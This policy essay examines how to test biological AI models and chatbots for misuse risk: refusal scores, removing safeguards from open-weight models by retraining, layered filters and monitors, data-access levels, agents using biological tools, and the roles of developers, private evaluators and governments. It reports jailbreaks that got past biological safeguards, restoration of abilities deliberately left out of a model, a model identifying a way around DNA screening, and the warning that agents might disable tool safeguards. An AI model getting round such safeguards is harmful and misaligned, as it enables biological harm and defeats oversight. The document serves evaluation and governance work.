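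A refusal score for an open-weight model therefore describes only the unmodified version. Beam's refusals may discourage a casual user, but they are little evidence of what a determined user could do with the model. A certificate for an open-weight model should depend on what the model can do after a skilled team has removed its safeguards and tried to improve its performance.

One safeguard that might survive is leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the most dangerous material from training data. The Frontier Model Forum says this is difficult to do without damaging useful knowledge, and that a model may work out the missing information from harmless material. Evaluators could give a team a fixed budget to restore the missing ability and report whether the team succeeded. The result would be more informative than a refusal score, but it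 would become less reassuring as retraining got cheaper.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no widely adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. They value open models for research and wider access, and propose that developers make a model more open as they show that it is safe. This is better than treating all open-weight models alike, because many are too weak to be a serious concern.

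Developers may argue that another open-weight release adds little risk if similar models are already available. BioTIER offers some support for this, because the least cautious model answered 379 of the 398 questions it should have refused. Such models also limit what strong safeguards on a closed model can achieve. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability.

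But if every developer compared its model with the latest open-weight release, many small increases could again add up to a large one. A fixed-year comparison, like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, would prevent this. It would also deny certificates to some models that add little to what attackers can already download.

### Should companies disclose results before and after safeguards?

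Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report what a model can do without safeguards and how it behaves with them. They consider four combinations of results:

| Capability without safeguards | Refusals with safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Reliable | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
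| No dangerous capability found | Weak | Possibly safe to release, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Reliable | Possibly safe as a restricted service, but not with open weights |
| Dangerous | Weak | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

Outsiders need a company's refusal results to judge how easily the public could obtain dangerous help, and its capability results to judge how much damage a jailbreak could do. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, they found that developers rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI's report on its o1 model was the most complete. Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, and Anthropic had mainly reported capabilities without them.

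The main objection to publishing detailed results is that they could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes dividing information between the public, trusted experts and the company itself. It recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that the information would not be dangerous or attract dangerous attention. But the Forum's members benefit commercially from keeping unfavourable results private, so they should not be the only judges of what is too dangerous to share.

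Bowen and colleagues want compulsory disclosure to approved government bodies and accept some limits on publication, which narrows the disagreement. A reasonable rule would require companies to publish overall results with and without safeguards, and to give the details to the certifier and the government. Marshall and colleagues treated their most worrying finding similarly, reporting that nearly all models had the same gap but not naming its subject.

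### Evidence that would be good enough

Some developers and researchers have begun borrowing the "safety case" from other industries, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a biological safeguard should first state who the attacker is and how much the unprotected model could help them, then give the rates of correct and mistaken refusals for each configuration and type of risk.

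Next, independent experts should attack the complete system with a stated amount of time and money. Counting the safeguard's failures is not enough, since even hundreds of unsuccessful attacks can miss a rare weakness. The experts should also report how long the first success took and how useful the resulting answers were. A safeguard that took a skilled team three months to defeat might be adequate against a novice, but not against a government laboratory.

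Evaluators should test the layers together as well as separately. Suppose 50 testers attack a model, the filters stop 40 of them, and the monitors detect 40. If the two layers fail independently, about two testers should get past both. But if the ten who beat the filters are also the ten whom the monitors miss, all ten get past both. The company can tell which case is closer to the truth by checking how many of the testers who beat the filters were detected by its monitors.

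The acceptable number of successful bypasses depends on how much harm each could cause and whether later defences, such as the DNA screening in RAND's strategy, would stop the attacker. As with uplift trials, a government should set the limit before it sees a model's results. Without an agreed limit, officials raised their doubts about Fable 5's safeguards informally, as SecureBio describes.

The company should also commit to repeating the tests after release, and say what result would make it restrict the model. A certificate might require a new review if the refusal rate fell by ten percentage points. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 points between May and July, which would have triggered a review. The model's score on harmless questions barely changed in that time, so OpenAI would have had to explain what users had gained from the weaker protection.

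## Which models and which harms should the tests cover?

Tests should cover any biological AI model that has a dangerous capability or was trained on especially sensitive data, however small. They should also cover severe harm to animals, crops and ecosystems. The best-known tests were designed for general-purpose models, and several concern only human disease. Broader coverage would cost more, and much of the cost could fall on university laboratories that have never run a safety test.

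### Few biological models come with tests or safeguards

Universities make most biological AI models, unlike the leading chatbots, which come from large companies. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024. Developers reported testing only 2.3% of them for any risky capability. Of that 2.3%, 68% were leading general-purpose models, which Epoch included in the count, so only about nine specialised models had a reported test.

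Many of the others probably didn't need one. Nearly half of the models in the database design proteins or small molecules, often for use as medicines. The models of most concern are the minority that predict the properties of pathogens or design whole genomes.

A widely repeated figure is that only 3% of biological AI tools have safeguards. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports 3% of 375 tools. The figure probably comes from an earlier version of Epoch's database. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described more than 360 models and reported that fewer than 3% had any safeguards. Epoch's newer figure is 3.2%, but over half of the models with safeguards are again general-purpose. Among specialised models, 1.4% have safeguards, which is fewer than 20 models.

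The other 97% of models are not necessarily dangerous. Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The 3% figure also includes only safeguards that developers documented, and Epoch did not check whether they worked.

Sources disagree about how many biological models anyone can download. The summary of the International AI Safety Report claims that most are open-weight, whereas Epoch found that about 23% release their weights. The difference may depend on which models researchers count. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones (apparently eight of 13) were fully open-source. The assessment found no link between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, so developers do not seem to be restricting the riskier tools more than the others.

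### Testing a model that can't answer questions

Evaluators can test a protein-design model by comparing its predictions with laboratory measurements, since it can't answer a written virology test. The public collection ProteinGym has 217 sets of measurements showing how mutations affect proteins. The model ranks the mutations by how well it predicts each altered protein will work, and evaluators compare that ranking with the measured one. Scientists created ProteinGym to measure how well models perform, but its data on viral proteins can also serve as a rough safety test.

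According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the developers of ESM3, a protein-design model, compared a version trained on all their data with one trained without sequences resembling potentially worrying viral proteins. The second version was worse at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins, but its performance on other proteins did not suffer unduly. The publicly downloadable version of ESM3 was trained on filtered data.

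Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, had similar protection. Its developers left its training data without viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that Evo 2 then performed poorly on tasks about viruses that infect humans. Some of the same researchers later restored part of the missing ability by training the model further, although the result was modest.

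The ESM3 and Evo 2 tests are good evidence that removing data can weaken a particular ability. They are much weaker evidence that the filtered models are safe, because users can retrain an open-weight model. The tests also measure prediction, and a model that correctly predicts a mutation's effect may still be unable to design a working virus.

Somebody has to make a design to check whether it works, and making it could cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use harmless stand-in tasks like those in the laboratory trials. Such a test might resemble the work in which researchers used Evo models to design 16 working bacterial viruses. But success with a small bacterial virus may be a poor guide to success with a more complicated one.

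### Capabilities, data or computing power

No regulator could test every biological model thoroughly, so a law needs criteria for which models to examine. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed three, any one of which would be enough: the developer claims that the model has a capability of concern, the model was trained on highly sensitive data, or its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations.

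In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues based their list of capabilities on American policy for risky laboratory research. A 2024 policy names nine worrying outcomes of an experiment, such as making a pathogen harder to detect, and four more that involve pathogens with pandemic potential. Pannu and colleagues described how an AI model might help bring about each outcome. They prefer listing capabilities to listing dangerous pathogens, because a list of pathogens cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet. When they wrote, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the capabilities.

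A trigger based on developers' claims is easy to apply, and academics usually want to advertise what their models can do. But if bold claims led to a review, some would describe their models more modestly to avoid one. Reviewers would need to consider a model's design and purpose as well as its developer's description.

Developers would find it harder to understate the computing power used to train a model, but computing power is a poor guide to danger in biology. Epoch could estimate it for only a small share of models, and the estimates ranged from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. None of these models would have reached the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the 2024 *Science* proposal or the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The EU's AI Act also excludes models used only for scientific research. A threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> would cover the largest biological models, but Epoch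 thinks progress in the field depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computing power, perhaps especially for abilities that people could misuse.

That makes training data a promising trigger, but regulators would have to decide which data are sensitive. Jaspreet Pannu told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that developers had no expert-backed guidance on this and were making their best guess. She and her co-authors had already proposed five "biosecurity data levels", in *Science*, and in the paper by Bloomfield and colleagues:

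| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes |
| 2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Worrying traits of viruses that are likely to infect people |
| 4 | Changes that make potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous |

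Level 0 data would stay open, and controls would become stricter at each level above it. Scientists working with the most sensitive data would run their code on a secure computer system and take away only results that had passed a check. They could not take away the parameters of a model trained on highly hazardous data. The rules would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can recall what is already public.

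The researchers designed the levels to control access to data, but a regulator could also use them to decide which models to test. For example, it could require a test before anyone released a model trained on level 3 or 4 data. Used alone, this rule would be milder than restricting access, because scientists could use the data freely and would face a test only if they wanted to release a model.

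One of critics' two main objections to data controls is that they may not work. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt whether leaving out pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous capabilities, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels rest on the assumption that a model needs data on what a virus does as well as its genetic sequence. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses survive and reproduce, and the levels would need revision if that became common.

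The other objection is that restrictions could slow the response to an epidemic. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes essential for detecting and responding to outbreaks. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that pandemic, when scientists around the world needed information about a new virus immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help only if the exception took effect within days, so a law should make it automatic.

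The best rule would probably select models for testing by their capabilities and training data, with computing power as a backstop. A small model trained on very sensitive data would then need a test, while a large one that designs industrial enzymes might need only a quick review.

### Agents that operate biological tools

Evaluators who test every worrying model separately could still miss what an AI agent can do with several of them. A protein-design tool is of little use to somebody who doesn't know how to run it, and a chatbot may know which tool to run but be unable to design a protein itself. An agent connected to the tool can choose it and use it to design the protein. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that products such as Claude Code and Codex have already made computational biology more accessible, because a researcher can state a goal and let the agent write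 and run the code.

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum also warned that an agent might reproduce some functions of a restricted tool using published papers and open-source software, or help restore an ability that a developer had deliberately left out. An agent might also ignore or disable a tool's safeguards. A tool that seemed adequately protected when people used it could therefore be unsafe when an agent uses it. The Forum wants evaluators to test agents and tools together, and to check whether agents can rebuild or modify tools.

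*From capability uplift to capability governance* similarly argues that what matters for biosecurity is whether combining data, models and laboratory automation makes work faster, larger in scale, more accessible or more autonomous.

Evaluators can't test every combination. One survey counted 1,107 biological tools, which form more than 600,000 pairs. Evaluators could instead assemble a standard toolkit from the most capable public tools and give it to each new agent. They could also connect one leading agent to each new tool that met a trigger for testing. With ten agents and 30 tools, this would take 40 rounds of testing, compared with 300 if they tested every agent with every tool. This method would miss some dangers, such as two new tools that are harmful only together.

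The company that makes the agent should do most of this work. It has far more money than a university group, and the developers of a biological tool can't foresee every agent that will someday use it.

### Harm to animals, crops and ecosystems

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to start with abilities that could cause human pandemics or similar disasters for animals, plants or the environment. But three of the four priority categories in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* refer specifically to humans. This emphasis comes from the American policy they adapted. Its general definition of risky research includes threats to crops, animals and the environment, but its top-priority category is about human pandemics.

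The biosecurity data levels have a similar bias. They rank data about viruses that could devastate animal populations below data about viruses that merely infect people. Data about plant viruses reach level 1 at most. As currently worded, the levels put no restrictions on data about fungi, although fungi and similar organisms cause many of the worst crop diseases.

Some tests of general-purpose models also focus on harm to people. Amazon's trial asked participants to plan an attack with at least 100 casualties, and one of SecureBio's tests covers only human pathogens. A low score on either would be weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone attack a wheat crop. Attacks on people and on crops require some of the same laboratory skills, but the attacker's other obstacles may be quite different.

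Three past outbreaks, none of them a deliberate attack, show that diseases of animals and plants can do catastrophic damage that a count of infected people would miss. In 2001 foot-and-mouth disease led to the slaughter of more than six million animals in the United Kingdom and cost roughly £8 billion. Potato blight caused a famine in Ireland in the 1840s that killed about a million people, although the blight infected none of them. A fungal disease of amphibians has contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which are probably extinct.

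Some hazards would threaten people, animals and plants at once. One example is mirror organisms, which do not exist yet and whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Scientists worry that they could evade immune defences and spread if somebody made and released them. Separate tests for human, animal and plant diseases might all miss these organisms.

Some laws already cover more kinds of harm than these tests do. American criminal law defines biological agents to include organisms that harm animals, plants or the environment. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court could halt a model because of an imminent biological attack that threatened more than $1 billion in damage. A livestock epidemic could easily cost that much without killing anyone. A developer that had tested only for human casualties would not know whether its model could contribute to such an epidemic.

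To fill the gap, evaluators would need questions written by vets, plant pathologists and ecologists, along with uplift studies that use harmless microbes from animals or plants. They would also have to measure harm differently. Lost harvests and slaughtered animals are fairly easy to count and price. Damage to an ecosystem is harder to measure, because people disagree about how to compare losing a species with losing a harvest. Evaluators could start by reporting how many species are at risk and whether they could recover.

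### What environmental risk assessment can contribute

Regulators have assessed the environmental risks of genetically modified organisms for decades. EU Directive 2001/18/EC governs their release in Europe. The Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on trade in these organisms and their movement between countries, describes a similar method in its Annex III. Suppose that a company wants to sell oilseed rape modified to survive a weedkiller:

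1. **Hazard:** Assessors compare the crop with its unmodified parent and list the differences that could cause harm. One possibility is that wild relatives acquire the new gene.
2. **Likelihood:** They estimate how often this would happen, based on which relatives grow near the fields and how readily the plants interbreed.
3. **Consequence:** They estimate the damage if it did happen. Farmers might lose control of some weeds, and those weeds might crowd out other plants.
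4. **Overall risk:** They combine the likelihood and the consequence. A minor effect that is almost certain may matter less than a severe one that is fairly unlikely.
5. **Management:** They consider measures such as wider gaps between fields, and advise whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The EU follows the same reasoning but considers consequences before likelihood. Its assessors must also look for delayed and indirect effects, including those on species the modification was not meant to affect.

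This method is difficult to apply to an AI model:

| What assessors need to know | Genetically modified crop | Biological AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer wants to release | One organism that they can examine | A tool that could help people design many organisms, most of which don't exist yet |
| Where harm might occur | The regions where farmers would grow it | Anywhere a user chooses |
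| Who will use it | Mostly farmers who have no wish to cause harm | Possibly an attacker who is trying to cause it |
| What to compare it with | The unmodified parent | Tools that people already have |

The likelihood step is the hardest. Assessors can measure how far pollen travels, but they have no comparable data on how many people want to cause an epidemic among cattle. An estimate based on ordinary use would also be too low, because an attacker would pick the place where an organism would do the most damage and try to defeat any control measures.

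Other parts of the method would work well for AI. Assessors compare a crop with its unmodified parent, and testers could similarly measure how much a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. Annex III also warns assessors not to treat a lack of scientific knowledge as proof that a risk is absent or acceptable, which would be a useful warning for a developer whose model had passed a weak test.

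The EU's staged approach to releasing modified organisms is also worth copying. Developers normally move from the laboratory to small field trials and then to wider use, and continue only if the evidence from the previous stage is good enough. A biological AI model could similarly go first to a few vetted laboratories, then to a larger group, and finally to the public. EU consent to sell an organism lasts at most ten years before it needs renewal, which would be far too long for an AI model.

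Environmental assessment already covers many legitimate uses of AI. A company that designed a soil microbe with AI would still need permission to release it in the EU, and assessors would examine the microbe itself. Tests of the model can therefore focus on misuse by people who would never apply for permission.

Evaluators could also use past assessments to create a new kind of test. They could describe an organism that regulators have already examined, ask a model to identify the environmental risks, and compare its answer with the regulators' findings. This would show whether the model could warn a well-meaning scientist about harm they had not foreseen. The evaluators would need to use unpublished assessments, because the model may already have seen the answers in published ones.

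### Choosing the gravest harms without overloading small laboratories

Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first for a good practical reason. Nobody has the resources to test for every biological accident or crime, and a disease that spreads can do much more damage than a toxin that affects only the people exposed to it. They also want to avoid obstructing research that is overwhelmingly beneficial.

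But this argument supports testing for the gravest harms, whichever species they affect. Evaluators could prioritise any capability that might contribute to harm that spreads by itself, affects a very large area and is hard to reverse. A human pandemic, an epidemic in a staple crop and a disease that could wipe out wild species would all qualify, but the poisoning of one herd would not. This standard would add some tests for animals and plants without requiring a test for every possible harm.

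A short review before any full test would keep the work manageable. If a full evaluation takes a specialist three weeks, evaluating all 1,196 models in Epoch's database would take one person about 75 years. Spending a day reviewing each model's purpose and training data, then fully evaluating only the most worrying 5%, would take about nine years, or one year for a team of nine. Such a short review would sometimes miss a dangerous model, so evaluators should also fully test a few of the others at random.

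Small laboratories should not have to design their own tests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed that the government or an outside organisation offer a standard set that developers could run easily. A standard set would also make the results fairer, since every laboratory would face the same tests. About 29% of the models for which Epoch had developer information came from cross-border collaborations, so laboratories would save more effort if other countries accepted the results.

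Evaluators could rely partly on earlier tests for many models. Epoch found that 253 of the 1,196 models were retrained versions of existing ones, including 58 based on ESM-2, a family of protein models. Evaluators could test the original model thoroughly and then check only what retraining had added. A short declaration would be enough for a model retrained on harmless enzymes, but one retrained on sensitive pathogen data would need its own test.

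## Who should run the tests?

No single kind of tester is enough. Developers know their models best but make money by releasing them. Private evaluators can be more independent, and some employ excellent biologists, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. Governments know more about real attackers and can have the power to stop a release, but the American testing centre is small and is moving closer to the White House. All three should therefore share the work. Developers would test every model, accredited evaluators not chosen by the developers would check the most capable ones, and a government body would supply information about threats and decide how to act on the results.

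| | Developer | Private evaluator | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Complete, from the start of training | Whatever the developer agrees to, often for a few weeks or less | By agreement in the US, often with reduced safeguards |
| Biological expertise | Strong at the largest companies, often missing at small ones | Strong at specialists such as SecureBio | Strong, but spread across agencies and national laboratories |
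| Classified threat knowledge | Little, unless a government shares it | Little, because few testers have clearances | The best of the three |
| Independence | The weakest | Depends on who pays and who controls access | Free of commercial pressure but open to political pressure |
| Capacity | Enough to test every model it makes | Small but growing | Depends on the budget |
| Power to act | Can delay or cancel a release | Can publish a warning | None for CAISI, but the European Commission can order a withdrawal |

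### What developers can and can't judge

A developer can test a model at any point in its training, with any settings, as often as it likes. Outsiders usually get a nearly finished version, so if they find a serious problem, the company has to fix it close to the launch date. Developers should therefore keep testing their own models, even if others test them too.

Problems start when the developer interprets the results. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI classed all three models as High capability for biological and chemical risk and judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced that risk. Stanford HAI's workshop report, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, quotes the evaluation specialist Rumman Chowdhury's complaint that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

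Members of the Frontier Model Forum use outside assessments to confirm their own findings, add independent methods and fill gaps in expertise. But they commit to these assessments only "where appropriate", so each company decides when to use them.

### CAISI's access and its weak position

The Biden administration set up CAISI, part of NIST, in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements, so five developers now give it models before release.

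By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since its first agreements in August 2024. NIST did not say how many concerned biology, and the centre also tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, so the centre need not employ every specialist itself.

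The centre has better access than many private testers, but it can't compel a developer to submit a model or delay a release, and in May it still had no permanent basis in law. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

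Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

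More money would help only if people outside the government could see what the centre finds. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether the government's testing follows its own rules.

Finding independent staff is also difficult. In April the administration removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up Anthropic shares to take the job, but White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Many of the people who understand the leading models best have worked for the companies that make them, so a government that rejected them all would have few well-qualified candidates.

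### Britain's institute and its new biosecurity lab

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made chemical and biological misuse one of its priorities. It has tested models' knowledge of microbiology and attacked the safeguards meant to block biological misuse, including those of ChatGPT agent. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute compared the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. This was real progress, but the experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute relies on developers' cooperation and, like CAISI, can't block a release.

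In October 2026 the British government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will start by helping to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government's description, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer carried, does not mention testing models, but the lab's mission also includes preventing biological threats, so it could take up testing later.

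The lab would have a conflict of interest if it ran the tests. The government is contributing £100 million, OpenAI £100 million and Anthropic up to £100 million. The companies' shares consist of computing power, credits for using their models, access and technical support. The lab would rely on the two developers for up to two-thirds of its resources, which would give it a strong reason not to upset them.

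### SecureBio and the AEF-1 standard

SecureBio has been more open about how it works than most private evaluators of biological risk. It helped write AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, and has explained how it follows each part of the standard.

SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, and another without filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and says publicly if they were not enough to support a conclusion. It charges some companies the cost of testing and others nothing, but it never accepts payment that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers can read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings.

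SecureBio keeps part of each test completely private so that it can compare a model's scores on shared and unshared questions. If a model got 70% on the shared questions and 50% on equally difficult private ones, the shared questions might have been in its training data. SecureBio also puts unique pieces of text, called "canary strings", in its tests to make leaks easier to trace.

Developers receive only overall scores and no solutions, which makes it harder for them to train a model to pass particular questions. But a company with only an overall score may struggle to work out what to fix.

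When it is safe to publish, SecureBio releases its own report or statement alongside the company's, so readers can see its findings in context. These are good rules, but AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes them could hire a tester that hasn't adopted them.

### Eight days with GPT-5.5

SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows why access matters. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off. The models still had their refusal training, and they declined so much of a protein-design exercise that SecureBio could say little about their ability to do it. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours questioning the models.

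SecureBio found that the models usually withheld practical details, which probably limited the help a novice could get. An experienced person might still use the models to identify obstacles and choose a direction for research. SecureBio had not systematically tested jailbreaks, so it did not know whether a determined user could get past the refusals. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", but left OpenAI to decide how to respond to this warning.

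For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, OpenAI also supplied the version without refusals that revealed the model's skill at evading DNA order screening. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from its models, but SecureBio kept control of the methods. SecureBio's experts judged that the model gave meaningful help even to specialists, although a person still had to make up for its limited judgement.

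### Can government testing keep up?

Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would have the NSA review models, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk. The Johns Hopkins certification plan reflects the opposite worry, that CAISI could not keep up. Scale AI, a private company the US institute chose to test models, has also claimed that in-house government testing is unlikely to meet demand, though the company had a commercial interest in saying so.

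Who is right depends largely on how many models the law covers. If five developers all matched Anthropic's recent pace of five models in four months, they would release 75 a year. A team that spent three weeks on each model could test about 16 a year, so the government would need five teams. Assuming six specialists per team at $250,000 each, the biological testing would cost about $7.5 million a year. That is three-quarters of CAISI's budget, but a tiny sum for the federal government.

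The Johns Hopkins argument is much stronger for specialised biological models, because there are far too many for one agency to test in full. Private testers are expanding, and *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025. But governments and private testers need people with the same rare combination of skills, so some of one side's growth may come at the other's expense.

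Gottheimer's point about clearances is harder to answer, because a tester who doesn't know what real attackers have tried may test for the wrong things. However, governments already give clearances to employees of private defence contractors and could do the same for biologists at testing organisations. The testers would also need secure premises and might not be allowed to publish everything they found.

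### Who pays, and who gets invited back

Developers that hire their own testers can choose lenient ones. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of an experiment with 473 factories there. For about half of the factories, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

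These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself, but it suggests that such reforms together can make auditors more honest.

Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would stop testers from depending on one company's fees. But if the Forum also chose the testers, they would still depend on the industry, so somebody else should appoint them.

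Developers can also gain influence over testers by investing in them. Scale AI won its agreement with the US institute in February 2025. Four months later Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive. An accrediting body would therefore need to check for conflicts of interest regularly, not just when it first approves a tester.

Even a tester that takes no money from a company needs its permission to test the next model, and the company could respond to an embarrassing report by refusing. Rules about fees can't remove that threat, but a legal right of access for accredited testers would.

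### Results that could help an attacker

Testers may discover information that would help an attacker, such as a weakness in a safeguard. SecureBio withholds information that models should refuse to give under its BioTIER benchmark, and consults academics, civil society groups and governments about other sensitive material. If it removes something, it says whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute similarly recommends that testers be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive questions and details of jailbreaks.

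The working group on evaluation practice that NTI (2026) describes is more cautious. It uses only public information and high-level discussion, and reviews its documents before circulating them. This should make its methods easier to share between countries, but the group can't use classified knowledge about attackers.

The developer needs the full results to fix a problem, and the government may need them to judge whether a release is safe. Sometimes another company needs them too. When GPT-5.6 Sol identified a known way around a commercial DNA-screening system, the system's makers had good reason to want the details, even though SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient in practice. Before they start, testers should agree on how they will warn outside companies of such findings.

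Governments have experience protecting dangerous information, but they can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results. Since CAISI stopped publishing, outsiders have had no way to tell whether it is doing one or the other. CAISI could publish the dates of each evaluation, the versions it tested and a brief conclusion without helping attackers, and let members of the relevant congressional committees read the rest.

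### The other safe harbour

Some researchers test models without an invitation. To check a biological safeguard, they have to send requests that look dangerous. Companies' terms of use generally forbid such requests, so the researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. In this context, a "safe harbour" means legal protection for people who test models, not for developers whose models pass.

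*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test models in good faith and disclose weaknesses responsibly. It also suggests letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, help decide which researchers qualify, because a company might otherwise exclude its critics.

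American law only partly protects outside researchers who test AI models. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But the policy doesn't prevent a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot's biological refusals counts as security research. In October 2024 the Library of Congress declined to exempt AI researchers from a copyright rule against bypassing technical protections. Officials thought most of the researchers' difficulties came from things an exemption would not have prevented, such as account bans. Some developers pay outsiders to find biological jailbreaks, but they choose who takes part and restrict what participants can publish.

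In biology, the law should protect only testers who register in advance, use named accounts, report their findings privately and do not publish dangerous answers. Claiming to be testing a model should not be enough, since an attacker could make the same claim. A company that suspends a registered tester should have to give reasons and allow a quick appeal. BioTIER already assumes that a few vetted people will test the most dangerous questions, so the main legal task is to let an independent body do the vetting.

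### Dividing the work

Several proposals would have different bodies test models and make the final decision. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the June executive order for letting the NSA director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess models and that agencies with security clearances keep the final decision. The centres work mainly for the government, so they would not depend on developers for money.

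Liu's proposal is about cyber testing, and the centres it names specialise in computing and defence. For biology, the government could use Los Alamos, which is also a federally funded research centre and has already run a small uplift study.

Scott Kupor, vice-chair of President Trump's new AI task force, has suggested that private auditors could report to company boards while officials check compliance and enforce the law, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A board could delay passing on bad news, so auditors should send the government the same report at the same time.

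According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California's transparency law already makes companies responsible for managing the risks and disclosing their evidence, and public bodies responsible for verifying the companies' claims. The study also finds that California needs a stronger evaluation ecosystem, since officials can't verify much without capable testers.

For biological testing, a divided system could work as follows:

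1. Officials use classified intelligence about attackers to write an unclassified list of skills to test.
2. A public body assigns an accredited tester at random and pays it from a fund to which all large developers contribute.
3. The developer gives the tester a version without safeguards and the version it plans to release.
4. The tester sends its full report to the developer and the government, and publishes a version without hazardous details.
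5. Officials run any tests that must stay classified, then decide whether to allow the release.

The last step would require a new law in the United States, and without one the officials could only give advice. The list of skills could also reveal something about the intelligence behind it. If the officials suddenly added a particular livestock disease, for example, readers might guess that they had learned of a plot. The officials could hide such an item among several others or keep it for the classified tests.

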